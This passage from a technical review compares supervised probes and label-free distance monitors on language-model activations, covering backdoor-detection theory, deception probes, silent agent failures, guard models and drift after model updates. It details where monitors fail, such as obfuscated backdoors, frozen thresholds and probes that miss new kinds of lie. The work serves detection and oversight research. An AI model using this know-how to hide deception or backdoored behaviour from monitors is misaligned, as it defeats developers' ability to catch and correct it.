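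The argument guarantees even less when the outputs are the same. A lie and an honest mistake can consist of identical words, with identical probabilities at every step, and the argument then doesn't require the activations to differ in a way that distinguishes them. They may well differ, since a model that knows the right answer has presumably computed it at some point, but that is a claim about how models work and doesn't follow from the output being a function of the activations.

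Label-free monitors have a further limitation, because they need the trace to be *unusual* as well as present. Thomas Read found a small example in which a rare event consists entirely of ordinary parts. It starts with a logical formula that has $n$ inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when the last two are both 1. A second formula agrees with it except when every input is 1 apart from the last. Read wrote the second formula so that, on random inputs, each of its gates receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. A monitor that checked each gate separately for rare patterns would therefore find none on the special input. An expanded version of the second formula computes the same function, but contains a part that switches on only when the first $n-1$ inputs are all 1. With 20 inputs, that happens about once in 524,000 random tries, so a check for rare patterns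 would catch it easily.

### A game between a backdoor and its detector

Read's example comes from Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which asks in general when a defender can detect bad behaviour without ever having seen an example. Their setting is a *backdoor*, a change to a model that alters its behaviour on a rare input, the trigger. They turn detection into a game over a class $\mathcal F$ of functions with outputs 0 and 1:

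1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ at $x^*$, and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

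The defender gets a full description of the function and can sample as many ordinary inputs as it likes, but has no labelled trigger and no copy of $f$ for comparison. This is much like the position of a label-free monitor with a reference set. The attacker knows the defender's method, which corresponds to the harshest kind of optimization pressure.

The trigger is chosen at random because an attacker who could pick it could take any two functions that differ on a few inputs and call either one the original. The defender could then do no better than guess.

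With unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of outputs. It measures how flexible the class is. The best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$.

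The winning strategy is to learn what normal behaviour would have been. The defender samples ordinary inputs, records the given function's outputs, and uses them to predict the output on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the result differs from the function's actual output. Each sample must be small enough to miss the few inputs on which $f^*$ behaves abnormally, but large enough to learn from, and both are possible only when $\varepsilon$ is small. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the functions differ on one input in a million. The proof's strategy then uses about 200,000 inputs per vote and, with enough votes, loses at most about 1.5% of games. If they differ on one input in a thousand, the bound gives no useful guarantee.

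The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The theorem therefore covers a model with seven billion parameters only if it misbehaves on far fewer than one input in seven billion. ARC thinks this may be a reasonable assumption for a model that deceives its developers, since training would expose and remove more frequent misbehaviour. The theorem does not cover an agent that cheats on every tenth task.

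Real defenders have limited computing time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence against backdoors exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Defence can also take much less computation than learning, as in their defence for decision trees, which is the nearest thing in the theory to a label-free monitor. A decision tree tests one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf. The defender counts the tests a given input went through, called its depth, and flags the input if there were too many. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input goes through 30 or more tests less than once in a million times. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, a long, specific series of tests must single them out in either the original tree or the altered one. A random trigger is unlikely to meet such a series in the original, so it probably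 meets one in the altered tree. The defender can therefore detect the backdoor from the trigger's unusual depth, without labels or samples and in the time of a single evaluation. The proof requires every input to be equally likely. The method also depends on knowing in advance which internal quantity to measure, and nobody has an equivalent of depth for a language model.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defense against backdoors does noticeably better than guessing when the programs are Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) and that programs can be scrambled by *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which hides how a program works while preserving what it does. The backdoor in the proof changes the output on a single input.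 A defender with unlimited time would succeed because the circuit contains all the necessary evidence, but no feasible computation can extract it, so a backdoor can leave a trace that is not usable in practice.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so carefully built. Christiano and colleagues think a looser kind of obfuscation is much more plausible, given how hard trained networks already are to reverse-engineer. The favourable theorem is also hard to apply, because a deceptive model would misbehave when its reasoning suggested that it was no longer in training, rather than in response to a random trigger. A defender who trained a new model to learn "normal" behaviour might get the same deception again, since a similar process produced the original.

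A developer who trains a model can keep its data and watch the whole process, an advantage that the game leaves out. In the hardness proof, the attacker builds the circuit from a secret key, and a defender with that key could easily find the trigger. ARC compares the key to the record of a model's training and suggests that this record might make detection feasible even when inspecting the finished model is not enough.

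## How the two kinds of monitor compare on models not trained against them

The formulas above depend on how far bad behaviour moves a model's activations, which only experiments can measure. Experiments on models not trained against a monitor also give a baseline for judging what such training does to it. A monitor that starts with an AUROC of 0.6 may well keep it after training, but that shouldn't count as robustness, because the monitor was weak to begin with.

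### How strong supervised probes are to begin with

Supervised probes can perform very well on models not trained against them. For example, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations after layer 22. Its training data pair instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and its threshold comes from 1,000 ordinary requests. On a separate set of lies told in role-play, it has an AUROC of 0.963 and catches 87% of the lies at a 1% false-positive rate.

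A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few cases at a strict threshold, even before any model is trained against it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents under pressure, includes an example. The agent runs come from Google's Gemini, and the probe looks for falsification in the layer-27 activations of a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes the transcripts. The probe's AUROC is 0.979. It catches 57% of the runs with falsification at a 2% false-positive rate but only 19% at 1%, so halving the false-positive rate loses two-thirds of the detections.

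### Backdoors, where labels seem to help

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, tested monitors with and without labels on the same backdoored models. Their label-free monitor measures how much each layer changes the activation at the last token of the prompt, and compares that change with the changes on 200 clean prompts:

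$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \Big\|\frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\Big\|_2 .$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of $\delta_\ell$ on the clean prompts. This gives one score per layer (32 for Llama-3-8B), and a Mahalanobis distance combines the scores into a single number. With 32 scores instead of 4,096 coordinates, 200 examples are enough to estimate a usable covariance matrix with a standard small-sample correction. Min and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 10% of clean prompts.

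Min and colleagues tested the label-free monitor on 14 backdoored versions of Llama-3-8B, which combine seven kinds of trigger with two kinds of bad behaviour. Without a monitor, the backdoors worked on 98% of triggered prompts on average. The label-free monitor cut this to 9.4%. They also trained several classifiers on the same per-layer scores, using labelled examples of triggered prompts. The best, a small neural network, cut the success rate to 5.6%. They tested each classifier on a kind of trigger they had left out of its training data.

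The 3.8-point gap is less reliable than it looks. One of the 14 models accounts for 5.5 of the 9.4 points in the label-free average, because the monitor missed 77% of its triggered prompts. That model also misbehaves on clean prompts, so the reference set contained the behaviour the monitor was supposed to find unusual. Without this model the label-free average is 4.2%, but we can't compare that with the classifier's 5.6%, which presumably still includes it. Min and colleagues also give no false-positive rate for the classifier, and any monitor can stop more attacks by raising more false alarms. The label-free monitor flagged 12.5% of clean prompts on Llama-3-8B, which is far too many for most products.

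Labels help an ordinary probe find a better direction within a layer, but in this experiment they could only change how much weight each layer's score received. Those weights affect which attacks succeed. One classifier, built from decision trees, gave 58% of its weight to a layer near the end of the model. When Min and colleagues ran their label-free monitor on that layer alone, the success rates of two of the most successful remaining attacks fell from 30% and 12% to 1% or less, but another attack's success rate rose from 5.5% to 41.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, using only the third layer from the end raised the average success rate from 0.9% to 14.2%. Reading every layer is less accurate on some attacks, but it is safer for a developer who has no labels to show which layer matters.

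The advantage of labels is clearer for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. LLMScan, a supervised detector that also uses the model's internal states, has an AUROC of at least 0.99 on three of the four models. On average, its AUROC is 0.16 higher than the label-free monitor's on Llama-3-8B and 0.03 higher on Qwen2.5-14B. But LLMScan needs labelled examples for every combination of model and attack, and it runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, while the label-free monitor needs only the pass the model makes anyway.

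### A contrast that isn't label-free

A direction that takes almost no training can nearly match a trained probe. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared the two on 17 concepts in six small open models with between one and three billion parameters. Each concept comes with about 250 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence expresses the concept and a matched one does not. The direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

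$$u = \frac{\bar h_+ - \bar h_-}{\|\bar h_+ - \bar h_-\|} .$$

On held-out pairs, this centroid contrast had a mean AUROC of 0.965, against 0.998 for logistic regression at the same layer. The median gap was 0.008. Logistic regression added 0.002 in the 54 of 102 combinations of model and concept where the contrast reached 0.99, and 0.119 in the 22 where the contrast fell below 0.95. Those 22 mostly involved deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation.

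A linear probe easily detected threat severity, causation and authorisation, so the contrast missed information that was present. The deception result is harder to interpret. Human raters approved only about 63% of the pairs for deception and causation, because many "negative" sentences expressed the opposite of the concept rather than just its absence. The test is also so easy for a trained probe that its true lead is hard to measure. Logistic regression scored exactly 1.0 in two-thirds of the combinations.

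The contrast needs labels, although Henry calls it unsupervised. Computing $\bar h_+$ requires knowing which sentences are positive, and the contrast is the same as the simple probe in the previous section whose weights are the difference between two class averages. In an early version of Henry's data, the pairs for exfiltration (smuggling data out of a system) had their positive and negative labels swapped by mistake in about 72% of cases. If the swaps were random, the difference between the averages would be about $0.28-0.72=-0.44$ times its true value, so a monitor with those weights would rank exfiltration below harmless text. Henry corrected the labels and extracted the direction again.

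Another method in the same paper comes much closer to being label-free. *Delta-PCA* takes the difference $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ within each pair and finds the main direction of

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} d_i d_i^\top = \operatorname{Cov}(d) + \mu\mu^\top ,$$

where $K$ is the number of pairs and $\mu$ is the average difference. Swapping the two sentences in a pair reverses the sign of $d_i$ but leaves $d_i d_i^\top$ unchanged, so the method doesn't use the labels within pairs. Like CCS (contrast-consistent search), delta-PCA still needs matched pairs and some outside way to settle which end of the direction stands for the concept. Its AUROC was only 0.007 below the contrast's at the layer Henry recommends.

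Although the average gap is small, delta-PCA sometimes does much worse than the contrast. When the pairs differ mainly in the concept, $\mu\mu^\top$ dominates the sum and delta-PCA finds nearly the same direction as the contrast. When something else varies more from pair to pair, delta-PCA finds the direction of that variation instead. Henry made 204 measurements across models, concepts and layers. In the 26 where the two directions disagreed most, delta-PCA's AUROC was 0.139 lower on average. Labels help much more when the intended concept is not the most prominent difference in the data.

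### Silent failures, where distance holds its own

The best evidence for distance scores comes from agents that quietly fail. For their benchmark, SILENT-Bench, Naagarajan and Streif had Llama-3.1-8B handle airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. A run succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the right state. Of the 660 runs in the main set, 596 failed, and in most of these the agent gave up. Only 66 failures contained an action that made the goal impossible to reach.

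On this set, the distance from successful runs had an AUROC of 0.787 (95% confidence interval 0.708 to 0.857). Naagarajan and Streif scored each successful run against a reference set that excluded it. They also tried monitors that don't use activations. The number of steps the agent took had an AUROC of 0.716, transcript length 0.640, and a distance between text embeddings 0.551. Asking another language model whether the run had failed gave 0.433, no better than chance.

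So the activations contain information about failure that these text monitors miss, but their lead over the text monitors shrinks on stricter tests. The AUROC of the activation distance falls to 0.679 after correcting for transcript length. On truly silent failures, in which no tool returned an error, it is 0.624, and the lower end of the confidence interval is 0.523. The same method gave AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81 on arithmetic problems, where a failure is a confident wrong answer, and 0.70 to 0.76 on questions about financial reports.

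Naagarajan and Streif also trained a supervised probe and report that it does worse than the distance score, with an AUROC of 0.793 against 0.842 on a smaller set of 165 runs. These numbers aren't comparable, because the probe never scored a run it had trained on, while the distance score was computed for all 21 successful runs using those same runs as the reference set. This made them look more normal than new successes would. When Naagarajan and Streif left each successful run out of the reference set when scoring it, the distance score's AUROC fell to 0.781. The two monitors are therefore about equal, with the probe ahead by less than its own variation between repeated trials.

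A tie is still a good result for the distance score, because both monitors had the 21 successful runs but only the probe also had 144 labelled failures. Those extra labels gave the probe almost no advantage. Naagarajan and Streif attribute this to the shortage of successes, since 21 examples are too few to determine a boundary in 4,096 dimensions. The idealised example from the previous section supports their explanation. With 21 examples of one class, 144 of the other and a shift of 4, a simple probe would have an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.998 for a probe with the exact direction.

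The probe was also at a disadvantage because it read the average activation over all the steps of a run, which can dilute a brief signal, while the distance score used the most abnormal step. Naagarajan and Streif accept that the probe could outperform the distance score with more labelled successes.

### Why failures of many kinds favour distance

A linear probe has one direction, but failures may move the activations in many. Suppose there are $m$ equally common kinds of failure, and each shifts the activations by $s$ standard deviations in its own perpendicular direction. The best a single direction can do is point equally towards all of them. Each kind of failure then moves only $s/\sqrt m$ along it, so the probe's AUROC is

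$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2m}}\right).$$

A distance score varies with the length of each shift, so its AUROC doesn't depend on $m$. The two compare as follows in 4,096 dimensions.

| Kinds of failure | Probe, shift of 4 | Distance, shift of 4 | Probe, shift of 15 | Distance, shift of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
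| 64 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The distance score starts to outperform the probe when there are about $2(1+d/s^2)$ kinds of failure, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $s$ is the size of the shift. This threshold is 38 kinds at a shift of 15 and more than 500 at a shift of 4. So variety alone rarely makes the distance score better than a probe whose developer has plenty of labels for every kind of failure.

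Kinds of failure missing from the labels are a bigger threat to the probe. A new kind probably shifts the activations almost at right angles to the probe's weights, which leaves the probe near chance. The distance score can still detect the new kind if the shift is large enough to stand out from the noise that the score picks up by measuring every direction. The probe also needs labelled examples of each additional kind of failure, while the distance score can keep using the same reference set of normal runs.

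Naagarajan and Streif looked for a single feature that marks failure on their benchmark and didn't find one. They used sparse dictionaries, which describe each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. On their agent runs, the best single direction had an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.80 for the full distance. But they built the dictionaries only from successful runs, so the dictionaries could be missing a direction that appears only in failures.

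Deception seems to come in several kinds too. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which studies Google's open Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters), probes restricted to one direction have AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recover the signal. In *AgentDecept*, the detector that covers concealment and equivocation as well as falsification catches 36% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate, down from 57% for falsification alone. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) recommends that organisations build a specialised probe for each threat they care about rather than a universal deception detector.

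A more powerful supervised detector also does worse on new kinds of lie. Researchers at Anthropic collected lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the models themselves to report whether they had lied. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. When they trained on half the kinds and tested on the rest, the AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75. These detectors are entire language models, so a lack of capacity can't be the main reason for the drop.

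Specialised probes work only for threats that someone has thought of. A distance score might catch others, but none of these experiments on lies tests a distance score, so its performance on deception is unknown.

### When the data change

Supervised probes can fail when the style of the text changes, even if the behaviour stays the same. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the probes have AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean test data but collapse when the style changes. Training on examples in varied styles restores the mean AUROC to 0.979–0.983 on styles left out of training. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the original training data was too narrow for the probe to find a direction that works across styles. A developer who notices this kind of failure can repair it with more labelled examples.

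Label-free methods that search for a concept can find a different one instead. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) showed that CCS may sort answers by whether a character in the prompt agrees with them, or by the presence of irrelevant extra words, instead of by truth. A character's agreement, like truth, holds for exactly one answer in each pair, so both satisfy the CCS loss equally well. The search then tends to find whichever is more prominent, or *salient*, in the activations.

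Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on more methods and more realistic data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a distracting feature to a random member of each pair. When the feature was a character's agreement, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suspect that agreement lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

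The next test used political statements labelled for both truth and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the truth labels. When the prompt asked about truth, nearly every method still followed leaning, except for a group of methods that combine many PCA directions. In a similar test on online comments, the answers followed toxicity rather than sexual content, even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

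Canavan and colleagues also trained a supervised probe on simple statements comparing two numbers, hoping it would learn truth in general. This probe too followed political leaning when the prompt asked for truth. Combining these labels with the CCS loss helped in some tests but not reliably. Labels prevent a probe from learning the wrong feature only if the labelled examples separate that feature from the intended one.

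If anything, these tests overstate how well the label-free methods work. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems, and used the true labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true". A developer without labels could do neither, and might not find out that the method had failed, because that also takes labelled examples of the behaviour.

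Bad behaviour is usually rare, which also makes monitoring difficult. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Rarity is less of a problem for distance scores, since their reference set is supposed to contain only normal examples.

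Distance scores aren't designed to detect a particular concept, so they can't detect the wrong one in this way. But they respond to anything unusual, which is a related weakness. Min and colleagues found that a reference set of general instructions doesn't work for email or programming tasks, where harmless prompts also look abnormal, so they had to collect new clean examples for each. Rebuilding the reference set can take little effort, though. When Naagarajan and Streif made their agent's word choice more random without changing its weights, the AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793. A new reference set raised it to 0.814.

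In another test, Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model as the simulated customer. The activation distance was more stable than a distance between text embeddings. Its score rose from 0.781 to 0.810, while the text score fell from 0.805 to 0.547. Both sets of runs had few successes (21 and 13), so the small rise probably means nothing, but the drop in the text score is too large to dismiss.

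### Adding outlier detectors to a trained guard

Since labels help with known failures and distance can respond to unknown ones, a developer might use both. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a benchmark called MOOD to test this. Its supervised monitor is a *guard model*, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Commercial guard models have already been trained on most known kinds of failure, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded certain kinds of failure. They tested the guards on seven of the excluded kinds, including jailbreaks, insecure code, extreme flattery, scheming, and lies about the use of tools.

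In one example, every tool call in the guard's training data succeeds, and every conversation with a tool call is labeled "safe". In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard raises no alarm because it has learned that tool calls are safe. An outlier detector can flag the conversation because the error message is unlike anything in the training data.

The guard alone caught 39% of the failures on average, at a threshold that gave few false alarms on familiar safe conversations. Adding two label-free outlier detectors raised this to 45%. One measures Mahalanobis distance in the activations, and the other measures *perplexity*, or how improbable the text is under a language model. Adding them improved recall by more than replacing the guard with one 20 times larger.

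The improvement is modest. The combination caught about a tenth of the failures that the guard had missed, and it still missed more than half of all failures. The benchmark also suits outlier detectors, since Feng and colleagues chose the failures to be unlike the training data. Because perplexity contributed to the 45%, that figure doesn't show how much an activation monitor would add by itself. The guard also reads text, so the result doesn't directly show what would happen with a linear probe in its place.

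The false-alarm rate behind these figures counts only safe conversations that resemble the training data. Unfamiliar safe conversations could raise many more alarms, and the benchmark includes ordinary conversations translated into Swahili to measure this. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers add such conversations to the training data so that the conversations no longer look unusual.

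## What ordinary training does to each kind of monitor

Most training doesn't use a monitor, but it still changes the model's activations. To judge how much of a monitor's later drop in performance comes from evasion, we need to know how much this representation drift causes by itself.

### How drift makes a monitor out of date

A frozen monitor applies parameters fitted before training to activations produced after it. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) models the difference between the old and new activations as random noise, a shift in one fixed direction, or a rotation. A linear probe's score changes only with the part of that difference that lies along its weights $w$, while Mahalanobis distance is affected by the whole difference because it compares each new activation with a mean and covariance from before the training.

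To see how much this can matter, take the idealised activations from earlier, which vary independently in 4,096 directions with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose each monitor's threshold flags 1% of benign cases, and training then changes the benign activations slightly, in a way unrelated to the probe's weights.

| Change in the benign activations | False alarms, frozen probe | False alarms, frozen Mahalanobis distance |
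|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Mean moves by 0.25 standard deviations in every coordinate | 0.5% to 1.9% | 67% |
| Spread grows by 5% in every coordinate | 1.3% | 98% |
| Spread shrinks by 5% in every coordinate | 0.7% | almost none |

A shift of 0.25 adds only 0.06 to the squared distance in each coordinate, but over 4,096 coordinates this adds up to 256, nearly three times the standard deviation of the total. The last row is the most dangerous because the monitor stops raising alerts. Harmful activations 15 standard deviations away would now stay below the old threshold, even though the distance score still ranks them above benign ones with an AUROC of about 0.97.

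Real drift is probably more concentrated than this, so the table may exaggerate the problem. But Mahalanobis distance magnifies drift in the directions where normal activations hardly vary, and Min and colleagues find that misbehaviour shows up most clearly in those same directions.

### Frozen probes after routine updates

A probe does badly when the drift happens to lie along $w$. A shift of 1.3 standard deviations in that direction would raise its false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%, but its AUROC wouldn't change if the harmful activations shifted by the same amount.

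In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze probes for harmful requests, along with a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, then replaced the underlying model with a publicly released successor. In the worst of 18 tests, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. It at least doubled in ten tests and fell by half or more in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed these changes. Developers can instead estimate the new false-positive rate from stored benign prompts, which requires no new labels. In a wider comparison across layers, this estimate flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC flagged 2%.

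Fine-tuning can damage the ranking too. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, froze them and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the weights, did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was also quantised. The loss also varied by concept. Probes for personal information lost that much in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes for whether a model should refuse a request. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information mostly survived the updates.

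Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found almost no loss after much heavier training. Tsatsos applied probes for harmful requests from four base models, unchanged, to the chat versions and to versions trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the main test changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In the two-cloud model, a 30° turn would leave 87% of the separation, but the probes on the DeepSeek-R1 versions kept 88% to 98%, presumably because part of the turn was perpendicular to their weights.

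These results can be reconciled. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. Duan used the same set for the refusal probes, the ones that rarely got worse, so the good result may not extend to other concepts. The threshold problem also appears in Tsatsos's data. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the DeepSeek-R1 versions.

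A probe can quickly become unreliable if the model it monitors is still in training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, although an affine map fitted without labels restored their performance. Reinforcement learning may cause less of this drift in activations. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that the available checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone had almost the same activations as their base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. If that is typical, drift explains little of what happens to a probe when reinforcement learning penalises its score.

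### Which model should supply the reference set?

The update studies above tested probes, not distance scores, so the effect of routine updates on a frozen reference set is still known mostly from calculation. Researchers who use distances often design their methods to avoid the problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes the mean and covariance from trusted prompts run through each fine-tuned model itself. This removes the drift, but any misbehaviour on those prompts then counts as normal. Keeping an old reference set instead makes harmless changes look abnormal.

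Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) try to avoid both faults. They fine-tune a trusted model to match the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then score new prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. The trusted model can learn the general effects of the suspect model's training, so these mostly cancel out of the score, but it shouldn't learn a hidden behaviour that none of the ordinary prompts triggers. The method therefore still depends on the choice of prompts, and it requires a short training run for every suspect model.

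Without such a correction, a comparison between an old and a new model will nearly always find a difference. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on random data unrelated to the behaviour under study. In all five models tested, a probe could identify which copy had produced an activation, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The size of the difference isn't very informative either. *Watch the Weights* (2025) used the length of the activation change as an anomaly score and found that it couldn't separate the behaviours fine-tuning had introduced.

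More specific scores may do better. The label-free signal in *CANARY* (2026) responds to fine-tuning on harmful medical advice but stays at chance after fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens.

### A test with known answers

A developer can also track label-free statistics of the activations during training, in the hope of detecting when a representation gets worse. Whether this works is hard to check on a language model, because nobody knows everything its activations should contain. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, therefore used small image encoders and a simulator that generates every image from three known numbers, two that set the shape of a pattern and one that sets its energy.

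The encoders were trained without labels, mainly to produce similar outputs for two random renderings of the same shape and energy. At regular checkpoints, Kakati froze the encoder and fitted linear readouts to predict the three numbers. Kakati then judged the label-free signals against *readability*, the average share of variance that the readouts explained on new images.

There were eleven signals: the training loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the features, and eight statistics of their geometry. One of these is RankMe, which uses the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the feature matrix:

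$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Three equal singular values give a RankMe of 3, while values in the ratio 10:1:1 give about 1.8. People usually read a higher value as better, since a low one can mean the features have collapsed into a few directions.

In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose and then fell abruptly, by 0.14 to 0.28, and never returned to its peak, while the loss kept falling and RankMe rose. Kakati compared declining runs with runs that used the same settings but didn't decline. Eight of the eleven signals had better values in the declining runs at every checkpoint after the decline began. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes helped little. Even the best combination of signal and method, chosen in hindsight, detected only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs of their start.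 Choosing a checkpoint by the loss or by RankMe lost a median of 0.21 in readability, no better than taking the last one.

RankMe can miss the decline because it measures how evenly the features spread across directions, regardless of what those directions encode. In nearly every decline, the encoder lost the same combination of the three numbers, while the other combinations stayed readable. Nonlinear probes didn't recover the lost combination, although some other readout might.

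One signal caught most declines, by accident. Kakati had computed it from groups of images with the same energy but different shapes. Building such groups requires knowing which factor is which, and a label-free signal is supposed to work without that human knowledge. Even this version of the signal moved in the direction that normally means improvement.

The result doesn't carry over directly to language-model monitors. The main encoder has 0.7 million parameters, all the images come from one simulator, and ten runs of a different training method (a masked autoencoder) on the same images showed no decline. The signals also rate a whole encoder, whereas a monitor scores individual inputs. But the experiment is a counterexample to the inference that a monitor must still work because the activations look healthy. The same caution applies to resetting a threshold on benign prompts. This brings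 false alarms back to 1% even if the layer no longer distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones, and a developer needs harmful examples to detect that failure.

### Using drift as the signal

Drift can also be evidence of a problem. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, sometimes makes it misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, try to detect this from how the model's activations shift during fine-tuning.

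They choose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait $t$, they give the original model instructions that embody the trait and instructions that contradict it, and take the normalised difference between the average activations as a direction $d_t$. At each checkpoint $k$ they run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average activation $\bar h^{(k)}$ has moved along each direction:

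$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t .$$

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, estimates the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements, and the monitor raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds 6%. The monitor is supervised, although it scores checkpoints instead of conversations, because calibrating it requires fine-tuning each model on four datasets and having GPT-4o judge the answers at each checkpoint.

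On three new datasets and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. Using only the length of the drift missed 24% of the dangerous checkpoints, using seven random directions missed 44%, and using seven directions from PCA, which finds them without labels, missed 18%. The monitor and these alternatives all used labels to turn movement into a prediction, so the comparison is between ways of choosing directions, and the traits chosen by people worked best.

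Nghiem and colleagues trained models on identical prompts about extreme sports with either safe or dangerous answers. For Llama, the safe answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones but only 21% as much predicted misalignment, so the monitor does more than detect that training took place. But it gives little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it first raised an alarm at the same checkpoint where misbehaviour crossed the 6% threshold. It was early in four runs and late in the other four.

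The calibration doesn't hold for every training method or model. When Nghiem and colleagues switched from LoRA to training all the weights, AUROC stayed above 0.9, but the old threshold missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and refitting it cut the misses to 16%. For models that were already misaligned, recalibration didn't produce a reliable monitor. They make no claims about deliberately hidden backdoors or models that behave differently when tested, and leave open whether the method works for reinforcement learning.

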